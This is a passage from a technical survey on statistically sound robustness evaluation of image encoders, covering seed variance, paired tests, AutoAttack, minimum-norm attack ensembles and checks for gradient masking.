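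To estimate σ_E from such a design, the evaluator first averages the probe results within each encoder. The variance of those averages estimates σ_E² + σ_P²/n_P, because some probe noise remains after averaging, so the evaluator subtracts σ_P²/n_P. One encoder is not enough to estimate σ_E, and the spread across its probes is no substitute. That spread can be zero however unusual the encoder is, because a solver that starts at W = 0 and uses every training image at each step returns the same probe each time.

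### Repeated runs of self-supervised encoders

*When Softmax Fails at the Top* compares SimCLR's usual loss with a modified one, training four encoders per setting and five probes on each encoder. It handles this nesting correctly by calculating each 95% confidence interval from the four encoder averages. The intervals range from ±0.18 to ±1.21 points, which implies a standard deviation between encoders of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points. The widest is for a ResNet-50 trained with the modified loss on CIFAR-100. Treating its 20 runs as independent would have shrunk the interval to about ±0.32, even if the five probes on each encoder had given identical results.

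Those are clean accuracies. Yang and colleagues come closer to repeating a robustness experiment. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with Barlow Twins, added a linear classifier, and plotted the results for ten seeds with and without their spectral penalty. They measured the mean adversarial distance, which is the average Euclidean size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds, over 1,000 test images. This differs from accuracy at a fixed budget because the mean can rise when images that were already far from any boundary move farther away, even if no more images survive the attack at that budget. Yang and colleagues give no numerical spread for the Barlow Twins runs and don't say whether they repeated the pretraining for each seed.

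Addepalli and colleagues reported the most direct figure, a standard deviation of 0.19 points for ProFeAT under AutoAttack, but it comes from only three reruns. If the scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.1 to 1.2 points. If the reruns were also all trained to imitate the same SimCLR encoder, the 0.19 excludes the variation between SimCLR encoders. None of these three studies provides a reliable estimate of σ_E for the robust accuracy of self-supervised encoders, and the value of 2 points used above is only an assumption.

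### Certified robustness over ten supervised networks

The most striking results on seeds come from supervised networks. Le and Cao (2026, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*) trained ten small four-layer ResNets on MNIST and ten on Mars photographs labelled for frost, changing only the seed within each group of ten. They ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation up to a size ε changes the network's prediction, and counted how many of 100 test images it certified for each network within five minutes per image.

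The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten networks. The image-noise column, calculated from the means, gives the largest standard deviation that testing on 100 images would produce if all ten networks were equally robust in general and the results on different images were independent. The last column gives the correlation, over the ten networks, between the results on the first 50 images and those on the other 50.

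| Dataset, ε | Mean certified (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Image noise, at most (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost, 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost, 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost, 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.31 |
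| Mars frost, 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost, 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.73 |

The maximum of 28.9 points, which Le and Cao also give as 28.8, is for MNIST at one perturbation size. They also mention a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. They do not state ε for this gap, but it probably refers to the same setting because they quote it beside the 28.8.

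On MNIST the differences between networks are real, because networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. The size of the spread, however, partly reflects the choice of ε. The mean falls from 81.6% to 22.3% as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, so a shift of 0.001 changes the result by about 30 points. The perturbation size a typical network can tolerate may therefore differ from the average by only about a seventh. With ordinary encoders at 8/255, by contrast, every seed scores close to 0%, so the seeds appear to agree perfectly. An evaluator should measure the spread at the same budget as the comparison it supports.

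For the Mars photographs, much of the spread could be image noise. At the four middle perturbation sizes, the standard deviations are at most 1.3 points above the image-noise limit, and the halves agree only weakly. Le and Cao doubt that more test images would reduce the variance much, which is convincing for MNIST but not for these four cases. With ten networks, even the lowest correlation, 0.31, is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8.

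They also compare the spread with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports a confidence interval. The largest improvement, 9.85 points, is smaller than the maximum standard deviation on either dataset. They are right to warn about the missing intervals, but for the Mars photographs they use the highest of six standard deviations. The other five are at most 6.3 points, and five of the 11 improvements exceed that. The papers also mostly study networks trained to be certifiable, which may vary less.

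These results don't transfer directly to robust accuracy. Certified results can understate robustness, so part of the spread may come from how easy each network is to verify. The verifier also certifies stable predictions even when they are wrong. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set test accuracy, which keeps the spread in clean accuracy artificially small (0.057 points on MNIST) and may mean that the networks trained for different lengths of time.

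### Does adversarial training reduce the spread?

There is some evidence that adversarially trained networks resemble each other more than ordinarily trained ones do. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, compared two supervised ResNet-18s that differed only in their starting weights. They constructed images, beginning with random pixels, that one network represented almost exactly like a real photograph. They then measured how similar the other network's features were for the constructed and real images, on a scale from 0 to 1. After ordinary training, the similarity was 0.61 when the images were constructed for one network and 0.56 when they were constructed for the other. For an adversarially trained pair, the similarities were 0.93 and 0.94.

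If self-supervised encoders behave the same way, ordinary ones need more repetitions than adversarially pretrained ones. But when Nanda and colleagues chose the constructed images to separate the two networks in each pair as much as possible, the similarity fell below 0.1 for both pairs. An attacker also looks for the worst case, so the high average similarity is weak evidence that two adversarially trained networks have the same robust accuracy.

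Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that the curvature of class boundaries was consistent across random seeds in supervised networks but changed considerably with the training method. This is compatible with large differences in certified share on MNIST, because equally curved boundaries can lie at different distances from the images.

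Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights have different vulnerable spots. An evaluator therefore has to attack every encoder separately, because reusing the perturbations made for one seed would make the other seeds look more robust than they are.

### How many encoders a comparison needs

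Suppose two methods differ by Δ points and σ is the standard deviation of the encoder averages, including the remaining probe noise. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ²

encoders, plus one or two when n is small, because the evaluator also has to estimate σ. The table gives the numbers for a difference of 2 points, calculated for a two-sided t-test. Its last column assumes that the evaluator can match the encoders in pairs whose results have a correlation of 0.5.

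| Standard deviation between encoders (points) | Encoders per method, unpaired | Encoders per method, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 |
| 3 | 37 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 52 |

The unpaired design would need about 3,300 networks per method if the spread were as large as Le and Cao found on MNIST at ε = 0.007. Three to five would be enough with a spread of 0.1 to 0.8 points, the range implied by the clean accuracies in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*. That paper's four encoders per loss are therefore reasonable for clean accuracy, but determining whether four are enough for robust accuracy requires an estimate of the spread, σ, at the perturbation budget being tested.

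A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With five encoders, the 95% interval for the true value extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. An evaluator who measures a standard deviation of 1 point and plans for six encoders per method may need about 35.

### Paired comparisons

Pairing removes variation that two results share. Suppose an evaluator trains a clean probe (SLF) and an attacked probe (ALF) on each of five encoders. Under attack, the clean probes score 38, 42, 40, 43 and 37%, and the attacked probes score 40.1, 43.8, 42.2, 44.9 and 39.0%, in the same encoder order. The average difference is 2.0 points. Treating the scores as two unrelated groups gives a standard error of 1.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Subtracting the scores within each encoder gives differences of 2.1, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.0 points, and their average has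 a standard error of only 0.07 points because most of the variation came from the encoders and cancels.

If two paired results each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Results from two probes on the same encoder can have a correlation close to 1. Results from two encoders pretrained with different objectives but the same seed number may be almost uncorrelated, since the encoders' weights soon diverge. Pairing by seed number then barely reduces the variance, and it slightly weakens the test because the spread is estimated from one difference per pair instead of two separate results.

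In the language experiment in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, sentence encoders scored 71.74 ± 4.23 with the usual loss and 76.36 ± 3.17 with the modified one. The ranges overlap, but a paired test gave p < 0.05. The test was one-sided, so it could only detect an improvement from the modified loss.

In *CÆNL*, Alqithami (2026) made a fuller paired comparison for supervised networks trained by active learning, which selects the images to be labelled. Over ten seeds, a new training penalty raised clean accuracy by 1.742 points on a ResNet-50 and 1.834 on a ResNet-18. Alqithami ran a paired t-test and an exact sign-flip test, which calculates how often the average difference would be at least as large as the one observed if each pair's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Both gains remained significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a study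 makes several comparisons.

The sign-flip test does not assume normally distributed scores, but it needs at least six pairs to produce a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Four pairs have only 16 possible sign patterns, so the smallest p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, even if one method wins every time. A design with four encoders per method must therefore rely on a t-test and its assumptions.

A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equal. Alqithami found slightly higher mean accuracy with a separately tuned constant penalty than with the adaptive one, and concluded that the data showed neither a difference nor equivalence. To claim equivalence, an evaluator has to choose the largest difference that would not matter and show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin in both directions.

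### Pooled predictions are not independent

Five encoders tested on 10,000 images produce 50,000 predictions. If half of them are correct under attack, the usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of 0.22 points. This is too small for two reasons. First, all 10,000 predictions from one encoder depend on the same initialisation. With σ_E at 2 points, variation between encoders alone contributes 2/√5, or 0.89 points, to the standard error. Second, the five predictions for each image all depend on how difficult that image is. If the five encoders succeeded and failed on exactly the same images, the extra 40,000 predictions would add no information, and the sampling error from the images would still be 0.5 points. Adding encoders doesn't remove that error, because the test images stay the same.

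The simplest remedy is to calculate one accuracy per encoder and treat those accuracies as the data. This accounts for variation between encoders, but the result applies only to this set of test images. To account for variation in both encoders and images, the evaluator can use a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, drawing whole encoders and whole images instead of individual predictions. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* follows the same principle in a different analysis, where each image is compared with others in its batch. This makes results within a batch dependent, so both the statistical test and the bootstrap treat each batch as one unit.

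### When only one checkpoint exists

Large encoders often have only one public checkpoint, and few evaluators can afford to repeat the pretraining. A comparison of two such checkpoints can still be precise. Suppose that under attack, encoder A is right and encoder B wrong on 450 of 10,000 images, and the opposite happens on 250. A leads by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.26 points, since only the 700 images that exactly one encoder classifies correctly affect the difference. An engineer choosing between these two checkpoints can rely on that result, at least for similar images and this attack.

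The claim that A's training method is better needs more evidence. With one encoder per method, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of √2·σ_E, so a 2-point gap is significant at the usual 5% level only if σ_E is below about 0.7 points. The same calculation applies to the earlier gaps between adversarially pretrained encoders, if each figure comes from one pretraining run. AdvCL's 0.35-point lead over supervised adversarial training under AutoAttack would be significant only if σ_E were below 0.13 points, which is implausibly small. DeACL's 6.2-point lead over ACL would be significant if σ_E were below 2.2 points.

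Yang and colleagues pretrained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet with their penalty and one without, then fine-tuned each on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds. Pretraining with the penalty led to much larger adversarial distances. This gap persisted across repeated fine-tuning, but we cannot tell from this experiment whether it would persist across repeated pretraining, because there is only one pretrained network per condition.

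Comparisons between families of methods have a related problem. Çağatan and colleagues tested seven self-supervised encoders, which differ through both method and luck, but only one supervised encoder, so their results can't show how much supervised encoders vary. If supervised encoders varied as much as the self-supervised ones, the supervised encoder would have to lie about 2.6 standard deviations from the self-supervised mean to be significantly different. Without that assumption, the experiment supports a claim about this supervised checkpoint only.

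Developers may also have chosen a public checkpoint as the best of several runs. The best of five runs that differ only by chance is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above the average, which is 2.3 points if σ_E is 2. Developers usually select by clean accuracy, so the effect on robust accuracy depends on how closely the two are related. An evaluator who can't repeat the full pretraining can pretrain several smaller encoders with the same method and use their spread to approximate σ_E. Smaller encoders may vary more or less than large ones, but this is still better than implicitly assuming that σ_E is zero.

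### Reporting the mean, the spread or the worst run

The mean over encoders, with a confidence interval, is the natural summary for comparing methods. Someone who plans to pretrain one encoder needs to know how far a single run may fall from that mean. With five encoders and a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the method's mean is ±2.5 points, while the 95% prediction interval for one new encoder is ±6.1 points. Papers often print a number after "±" without saying whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, which in this example would be 2.0, 0.9 and 2.5 points.

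The worst run is relevant if a poor encoder would do serious harm and nobody will test it before use. But it has a serious flaw as a statistic for comparing methods, because it gets worse as the number of runs increases, so using it penalises methods that are tested more thoroughly. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the worst encoder is expected to be 1.7 points below the mean with three runs, 3.1 with ten and 3.7 with 20. Taking the worst result over attacks on one classifier is different, since each attack gives an upper bound on the same robust accuracy. The final number can depend on whether an evaluator takes the minimum or the average first.

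Reporting only the best run is harder to justify. Le and Cao object that it treats the seed as a setting to be tuned on the test data. On their Mars photographs, the best network on one half of the images would often have lost its lead on the other half. One defence of the practice is that a certificate applies to a particular network, so the developer may as well deploy the one with the most certified images. Choosing the best encoder is legitimate if the choice is made on validation images and the claim is only about that encoder. For a claim about the method, the reader needs the result of every run, which for ten encoders takes a single row of numbers.

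## Running several attacks and reporting the worst

All attacks on one classifier give upper bounds on the same robust accuracy, so within one threat model the lowest bound is the tightest.

### Three summaries of the same results

For n images and m attacks, let sᵢₐ be 1 if the classifier is still correct on image i under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy under attack a is then Acc_a = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢₐ. An evaluator can summarise the results in three ways:

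- Per-example worst case: (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ sᵢₐ
- Lowest single-attack accuracy: minₐ Acc_a
- Average over attacks: (1/m) Σₐ Acc_a

For any attack b, minₐ sᵢₐ ≤ sᵢᵦ, because the minimum on the left includes b. Averaging both sides over the images shows that the per-example worst case is at most Acc_b. This holds for every b, including the attack with the lowest accuracy. The smallest of m numbers also can't exceed their average, and an image that is correct under every allowed change is correct under all m attacks. Together these steps give

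robust accuracy ≤ per-example worst case ≤ lowest single-attack accuracy ≤ average over attacks.

In this example, a model correctly classifies ten clean images. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1 to 4, B images 3 to 7, and C only image 8, so its accuracy is 60% under A, 50% under B and 90% under C. It classifies images 9 and 10 correctly under all three attacks. The table also shows the results without C, and with a fourth attack, D, that causes no errors.

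| Attacks run | Average (%) | Lowest single attack (%) | Per-example worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55.0 | 50 | 30 |
| A, B and C | 66.7 | 50 | 20 |
| A, B, C and D | 75.0 | 50 | 20 |

Attack C is weak, but it succeeds on some examples where A and B fail. Adding it lowers the per-example worst case by 10 points, which makes the measurement more accurate, but raises the average by almost 12 points. Adding D changes neither minimum and raises the average again. An evaluator who reports averages can make any classifier look robust by adding weak attacks. Croce and colleagues list averaging over attacks among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

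The three accuracies alone do not determine the 20%. If the attacks broke different images, they would break 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 images and leave 0%. If B broke every image that A and C break, 50% would survive. Real attacks are often closer to the second case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-example worst case. They still recommend the per-example figure, which also avoids inconclusive comparisons where one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y.

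Adding a weak attack can't distort the worst-case result, but an attack that exceeds the budget because of a programming error can, since its false successes count. The evaluator should therefore save each successful image, check that it lies within the budget, and classify it again. The unaltered image should also count as one of the attacks, because δ = 0 is always allowed. Otherwise, the attacks could raise the score by accidentally correcting an image that the classifier gets wrong.

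### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein assembled the most widely used set of attacks, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Its four attacks use the same settings across datasets, models and norms. Two of them use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Component | How it searches | A typical reason for failure |
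|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Climbs the usual loss | Large gaps between scores make the gradient vanish |
| APGD with the difference of logits ratio | Climbs a loss that ignores the scale of the scores | The gradient vanishes inside the encoder |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a class boundary | The gradient points away from the nearest boundary |
| Square Attack | Changes random square patches and keeps changes that help, using only the scores | The number of trials is too small, or the classifier is random |

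Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different attacks. On some classifiers, one attack fails almost completely but at least one of the others works. Attacks that leave a classifier with similar accuracy can also succeed on different images, as A and B do in the example. Both benefits disappear if the attacks share a weakness. Carlini and colleagues warn against running near-duplicates, such as PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which differ only in PGD's random first step.

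AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and drops each image once an attack succeeds on it. In the example, A would run on all ten images, B on the six that remain, and C on the last three, which makes 19 runs instead of 30. Starting with B, the strongest attack, would reduce this to 18, and starting with C would raise it to 24. The order affects only the number of runs, since the same two images survive whatever the order.

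With early stopping, the log of the sequence A, B, C would show accuracies of 60%, 30% and 20%, where the 30% is the combined result of A and B, not the accuracy under B alone. A study that uses early stopping can therefore report the per-example worst case, but it can't calculate the average or compare the strength of the individual attacks. To check whether one attack is failing, the evaluator has to run each attack separately on all the images.

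*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the manual choice of components with an automatic search. It searches for combinations of AutoAttack's components that succeed often with few steps.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Under the rules that Croce and colleagues published in 2021, a classifier must meet three conditions:

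- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
- It does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying.

Defences that don't meet these conditions often make standard attacks fail without removing the adversarial perturbations. An ordinary encoder with a linear probe meets all three. The dithering defence of Belousov and colleagues would fail the first, because rounding pixel values to a few levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

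The leaderboard's maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on submitted figures. When AutoAttack flags a result as possibly unreliable, they try attacks designed for that model. They also accept such attacks from outsiders. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy from any evaluation, so a model's published bound can tighten after it enters the leaderboard. The maintainers promised to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beat it with similar compute.

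That had not happened by July 2026, when Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, described RobustBench as still using AutoAttack at fixed budgets in the maximum and Euclidean norms. They object that one budget can give a misleading ranking, that AutoAttack doesn't estimate how much a stronger search would find, and that its users can't trade accuracy against computation.

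### Minimum-norm ensembles

The alternative that Scionis and colleagues propose uses minimum-norm attacks. Instead of testing whether an adversarial perturbation exists within a given budget, such an attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. If attack a finds one of size dₐ(x) for image x, the ensemble keeps the smallest result,

d(x) = minₐ dₐ(x),

and estimates robust accuracy at any budget ε as the share of images with d(x) > ε. An image counts as robust at ε only if every attack needed more than ε, so this is the per-example worst case at all budgets at once. With AutoAttack, the evaluator would need a separate run for each budget.

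They measured computation in queries, the number of forward and backward passes through the model. They began with seven attack algorithms, along with variants that restart from random points or aim at a particular wrong class, and capped each run at 1,000 queries. They then built the ensemble greedily, at each step giving more queries to the attack that would most reduce, per added query, the gap between the ensemble's curve and the curve from the entire pool. They built the ensembles on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The table compares the largest ensemble, which uses 12,000 queries per image, with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. A positive difference means the new ensemble found a lower accuracy.

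| Norm | Models on which it matches or beats AutoAttack at the standard budget | Mean difference (points) | Models on which it matches or beats AutoAttack over the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values (ℓ₁) | 10 of 13 | 0.6 | 13 of 13 |
| Euclidean (ℓ₂) | 13 of 13 | 1.5 | 12 of 13 |
| Maximum (ℓ∞) | 5 of 13 | −0.2 | 10 of 13 |

In the maximum norm, which most studies of self-supervised robustness use, AutoAttack is still slightly better at the standard budget. It also needs fewer queries there, between 192 and 6,691 per image, because it stops attacking an image once the model misclassifies it. The case for the new ensembles rests mainly on the other norms and on the full curve. Unlike AutoAttack, the ensembles draw only on attacks that rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that models with misleading gradients may therefore look more robust than they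 are.

The full curve across attack budgets matters when the ranking of two models depends on the budget. At the standard Euclidean budget, a CIFAR-10 model trained against three norms trailed another by 12.2 points under AutoAttack, but it led at larger budgets. When Scionis and colleagues varied the Euclidean budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five ranks. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two ranks in the maximum norm, but they observed only one pair change order above the standard budget. Most of the ImageNet reordering therefore probably happens at smaller budgets, which are needed to separate ordinary encoders.

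They also suggest a way to save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model, because further queries can only lower its curve. This settles the ranking on their benchmark but does not prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, and an attack outside the pool might lower it. The same applies to every comparison of accuracies under attack in this field. Proving the order would require a certified lower bound for the stronger model that exceeds the weaker model's upper bound.

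### Signs that an attack is failing

A minimum over attacks that all work badly is still a loose bound. Carlini and colleagues list observations that should make an evaluator suspicious.

The clearest sign that an iterative attack is too weak is that a one-step attack succeeds more often. An iterative attack can reach any point that a single step can, so with good settings it should do at least as well. If it doesn't, the step size may be wrong, or the search may be stuck at a local optimum, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives as a likely explanation. The one-step attack succeeded more often at the smaller budget against the SimCLR encoder that Çağatan and colleagues tested on ImageNet, so the encoder's accuracy under 40-step PGD is not a tight upper bound on its robust accuracy.

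A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is suspicious for a similar reason. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and also has the gradients. If a gradient-free search succeeds more often, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because they can have equal average success even when the black-box attack breaks many images that the white-box attack misses. Those images are also the best place to look for the cause. An embedding attack that beats an attack on the classifier is a similar warning sign.

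If doubling the number of attack steps still lowers accuracy, the attack has not converged and needs more steps. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although some defences have required a million. If more steps do not lower accuracy, the attack may have found nearly all the adversarial examples it can, or it may be stuck. Plotting the loss for individual images helps to distinguish these cases, because a working attack should improve the loss on most steps.

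If accuracy levels off as an attack takes more steps, that does not show that the bound is tight, because an attack with a different loss or search method may lower accuracy further. RoCL's accuracy barely changed between 20 and 100 PGD steps in the original experiments, but when Fan and colleagues tested the same method with a clean probe, accuracy was 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD.

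Several other checks are simple to run:

- Accuracy should never rise when the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one.
- At a very large budget, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If the attacker may change each pixel by half its range, every image can become the same uniform grey. A classifier for ten equally common classes then can't be right on more than 10% of the images.
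- Random sampling should not find adversarial perturbations that a gradient attack misses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests trying 100,000 or more random points per image.
- The attack should succeed on a similar model without the defence. If it fails there too, some other component is probably interfering with it.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) identifies a large gap between one-step attacks and stronger ones as another warning sign of gradient masking. It finds signs of masking in two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter.

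None of these signs is conclusive. Carlini and colleagues say that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check. A failed check usually shows that the attack is flawed, but not how far accuracy will fall once the evaluator fixes it.

### Encoders with random components

An encoder that adds noise to the image or its features, or leaves dropout on at test time, gives a different gradient each time. An attack that uses one gradient per step partly follows the noise, and one step may undo the previous one.

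The remedy is to average. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, optimise

J(x′) = (1/K) Σₖ ℓ(F(x′; ωₖ), y),

where F is the whole system, ωₖ is the k-th random draw and K is the number of draws. For a deterministic system, K = 1 is enough. The field calls this method expectation over transformation.

Averaging the gradient over several draws makes its sign more reliable. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and gives the correct sign 84% of the time, but the attack takes 100 times as much computation.

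Carlini and colleagues suggest checking the attack by fixing the randomness at one value. The attack should then succeed. If it fails, the randomness is not what protects the model. Comparing it with black-box attacks is less useful here, because current gradient-free attacks also do badly on randomised models.

Random components also complicate the minimum. If a classifier has a 10% chance of misclassifying a given image on each attempt, 20 attempts will produce at least one error 88% of the time. Counting the image as broken after a single error would therefore exaggerate the attack's success. The evaluator should fix each perturbation, estimate its error rate on new random draws, and only then take the worst perturbation for each image. Using the same draws to choose the worst perturbation and estimate its error rate would still exaggerate the attack's success somewhat.

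### What stronger attacks change for self-supervised encoders

Addepalli and colleagues tested their encoders with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack, using a probe trained on clean images. The first three number columns below give the accuracy under PGD minus the accuracy under AutoAttack. The last two give the lead of DeACL, a self-supervised method, over TRADES, the supervised baseline. All values are in percentage points.

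| Network and dataset | Gap, TRADES | Gap, DeACL | Gap, ProFeAT | DeACL's lead, PGD | DeACL's lead, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.75 | 4.82 | 2.53 | +3.62 | +0.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 3.08 | 9.01 | 5.34 | +4.70 | −1.23 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 2.70 | 8.24 | 2.55 | +2.80 | −2.74 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 3.14 | 8.84 | 5.15 | +3.80 | −1.90 |

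An evaluator who used only PGD would conclude that the self-supervised encoder is more robust than the supervised one in all four settings. With AutoAttack, it is less robust in three of them, even though the encoders and probes are the same. Changing the attack also reverses the order of the two self-supervised methods on the larger network. On CIFAR-10, DeACL leads ProFeAT by 2.6 points under PGD and trails it by 3.1 under AutoAttack.

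Addepalli and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of gradient masking and say that ProFeAT has a smaller gap than every baseline in every setting. In their own figures, ProFeAT's gap is smaller than DeACL's in all four settings but larger than that of TRADES in three. A gap shows that PGD gave a loose bound, which could be due to masked gradients, but also to the scale of the probe's scores or a loss that leads the search towards the wrong class.

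A single attack can detect most of the gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under the AutoAttack ensemble. For some experiments, Addepalli and colleagues used GAMA, which is much faster than AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, DeACL had 32.66% accuracy under PGD, 24.66% under GAMA and 23.92% under AutoAttack. GAMA therefore detected about nine-tenths of the gap, although the PGD figure is a mean over three reruns.

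The effect is far larger for ordinary encoders tested with FGSM alone. In *Sharpness & Shift-Aware Self-Supervised Learning*, Tran, Duong and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary SimCLR ResNet-50 encoder on CIFAR-10 and added a linear classifier. The classifier reached 93.04% clean accuracy and 64.15% under FGSM at 8/255. Their method, which favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights change, reached 69.47% under the same attack. They describe this as robustness gained without adversarial training.

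These figures are implausible as estimates of robust accuracy when compared with other results. Kim and colleagues measured 0.63% for an ordinary SimCLR encoder on the same dataset at the same budget, using a ResNet-18 and 20-step PGD. The best adversarially trained model on RobustBench in 2021, a much larger network trained with extra data, reached 66.56% robust accuracy. If FGSM gave a tight bound, an ordinary encoder would nearly match that model, and the new method would beat it by almost 3 points.

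The 64.15% is correct for one attack, but it is only a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that FGSM should never be the only attack in an evaluation. The 5.3-point lead over SimCLR is also doubtful evidence of greater robustness, because both encoders may fall close to 0% under PGD. The lead would then show only that a single gradient step works less well on one of them. Running 20-step PGD on the same two classifiers would be a quick test.

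### Where the minimum stops helping

The lowest accuracy across several attacks is easy to interpret only if all the attacks share one threat model. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained against maximum-norm attacks and another trained against ℓ₁ attacks. Under AutoAttack, the first kept 66.5% accuracy in the maximum norm and 9.1% in the ℓ₁ norm, while the second kept 35.5% in the maximum norm and 52.0% in the ℓ₁ norm. The first model is 31 points ahead in the maximum norm but 26 points behind if the evaluator takes each model's lower figure. That lower figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy against an attacker who may use either norm. Allowing either norm is a legitimate threat model, but it differs from allowing only one, and its result depends on the relative sizes of the two perturbation budgets.

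Taking the minimum accuracy over different budgets in the same norm adds no information, because the largest budget should always give the lowest accuracy. If a smaller budget gives lower accuracy, an attack has failed.

A fixed ensemble can also miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack, designed for the particular model, would find. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of an evaluation, because standard attacks were tuned on earlier defences. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, since a model can become resistant to that attack alone. This warning applies to adversarial linear fine-tuning (ALF), where the earlier results for RoCL, ACL and AdvCL come from PGD only, so a convincing test needs attacks other than the one used to train the probe.

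Each additional attack can lower an encoder's worst-case score but never raise it, so an encoder tested with AutoAttack and two adaptive attacks will tend to look weaker than one tested with PGD alone. For a fair ranking, evaluators need to run the same standard attacks on every encoder. If they design an adaptive attack for one encoder, they need to make a comparable attempt on the others.

The computation required grows quickly, especially for robust models, because early stopping saves no queries on images that survive every attack. By Scionis and colleagues' query counts, AutoAttack makes nearly 10,000 queries on an image that it cannot break. Attacking a classifier with 50% accuracy under attack therefore takes about 5,000 queries per image, or 50 million for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Four encoders with five probes each would require about a billion encoder passes. An evaluator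 can use one strong attack while choosing settings and keep the full ensemble for the final results, as Addepalli and colleagues did with GAMA and AutoAttack. Testing fewer images also saves computation, but with 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of 1.6 points. That is larger than two of DeACL's four differences from TRADES under AutoAttack, although testing both encoders on the same images would cancel part of the error.

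## Combining runs and attacks into one number: a published comparison recomputed

An evaluator who trains several encoders per method and runs several attacks on each must reduce a grid of accuracies to one number. Evaluators usually take the minimum over attacks and the mean over seeds, and the result depends on which they take first.

### Minimum first or mean first

Let aₛₖ be the accuracy of seed s under attack k, with S seeds in total. The two possible orders are:

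- Minimum first: (1/S) Σₛ minₖ aₛₖ
- Mean first: minₖ (1/S) Σₛ aₛₖ

Suppose seed 1 has 40% accuracy under attack A and 30% under attack B, while seed 2 has 30% under A and 40% under B. Averaging each seed's lowest accuracy gives 30%, whereas averaging over seeds for each attack and then taking the lower mean gives 35%.

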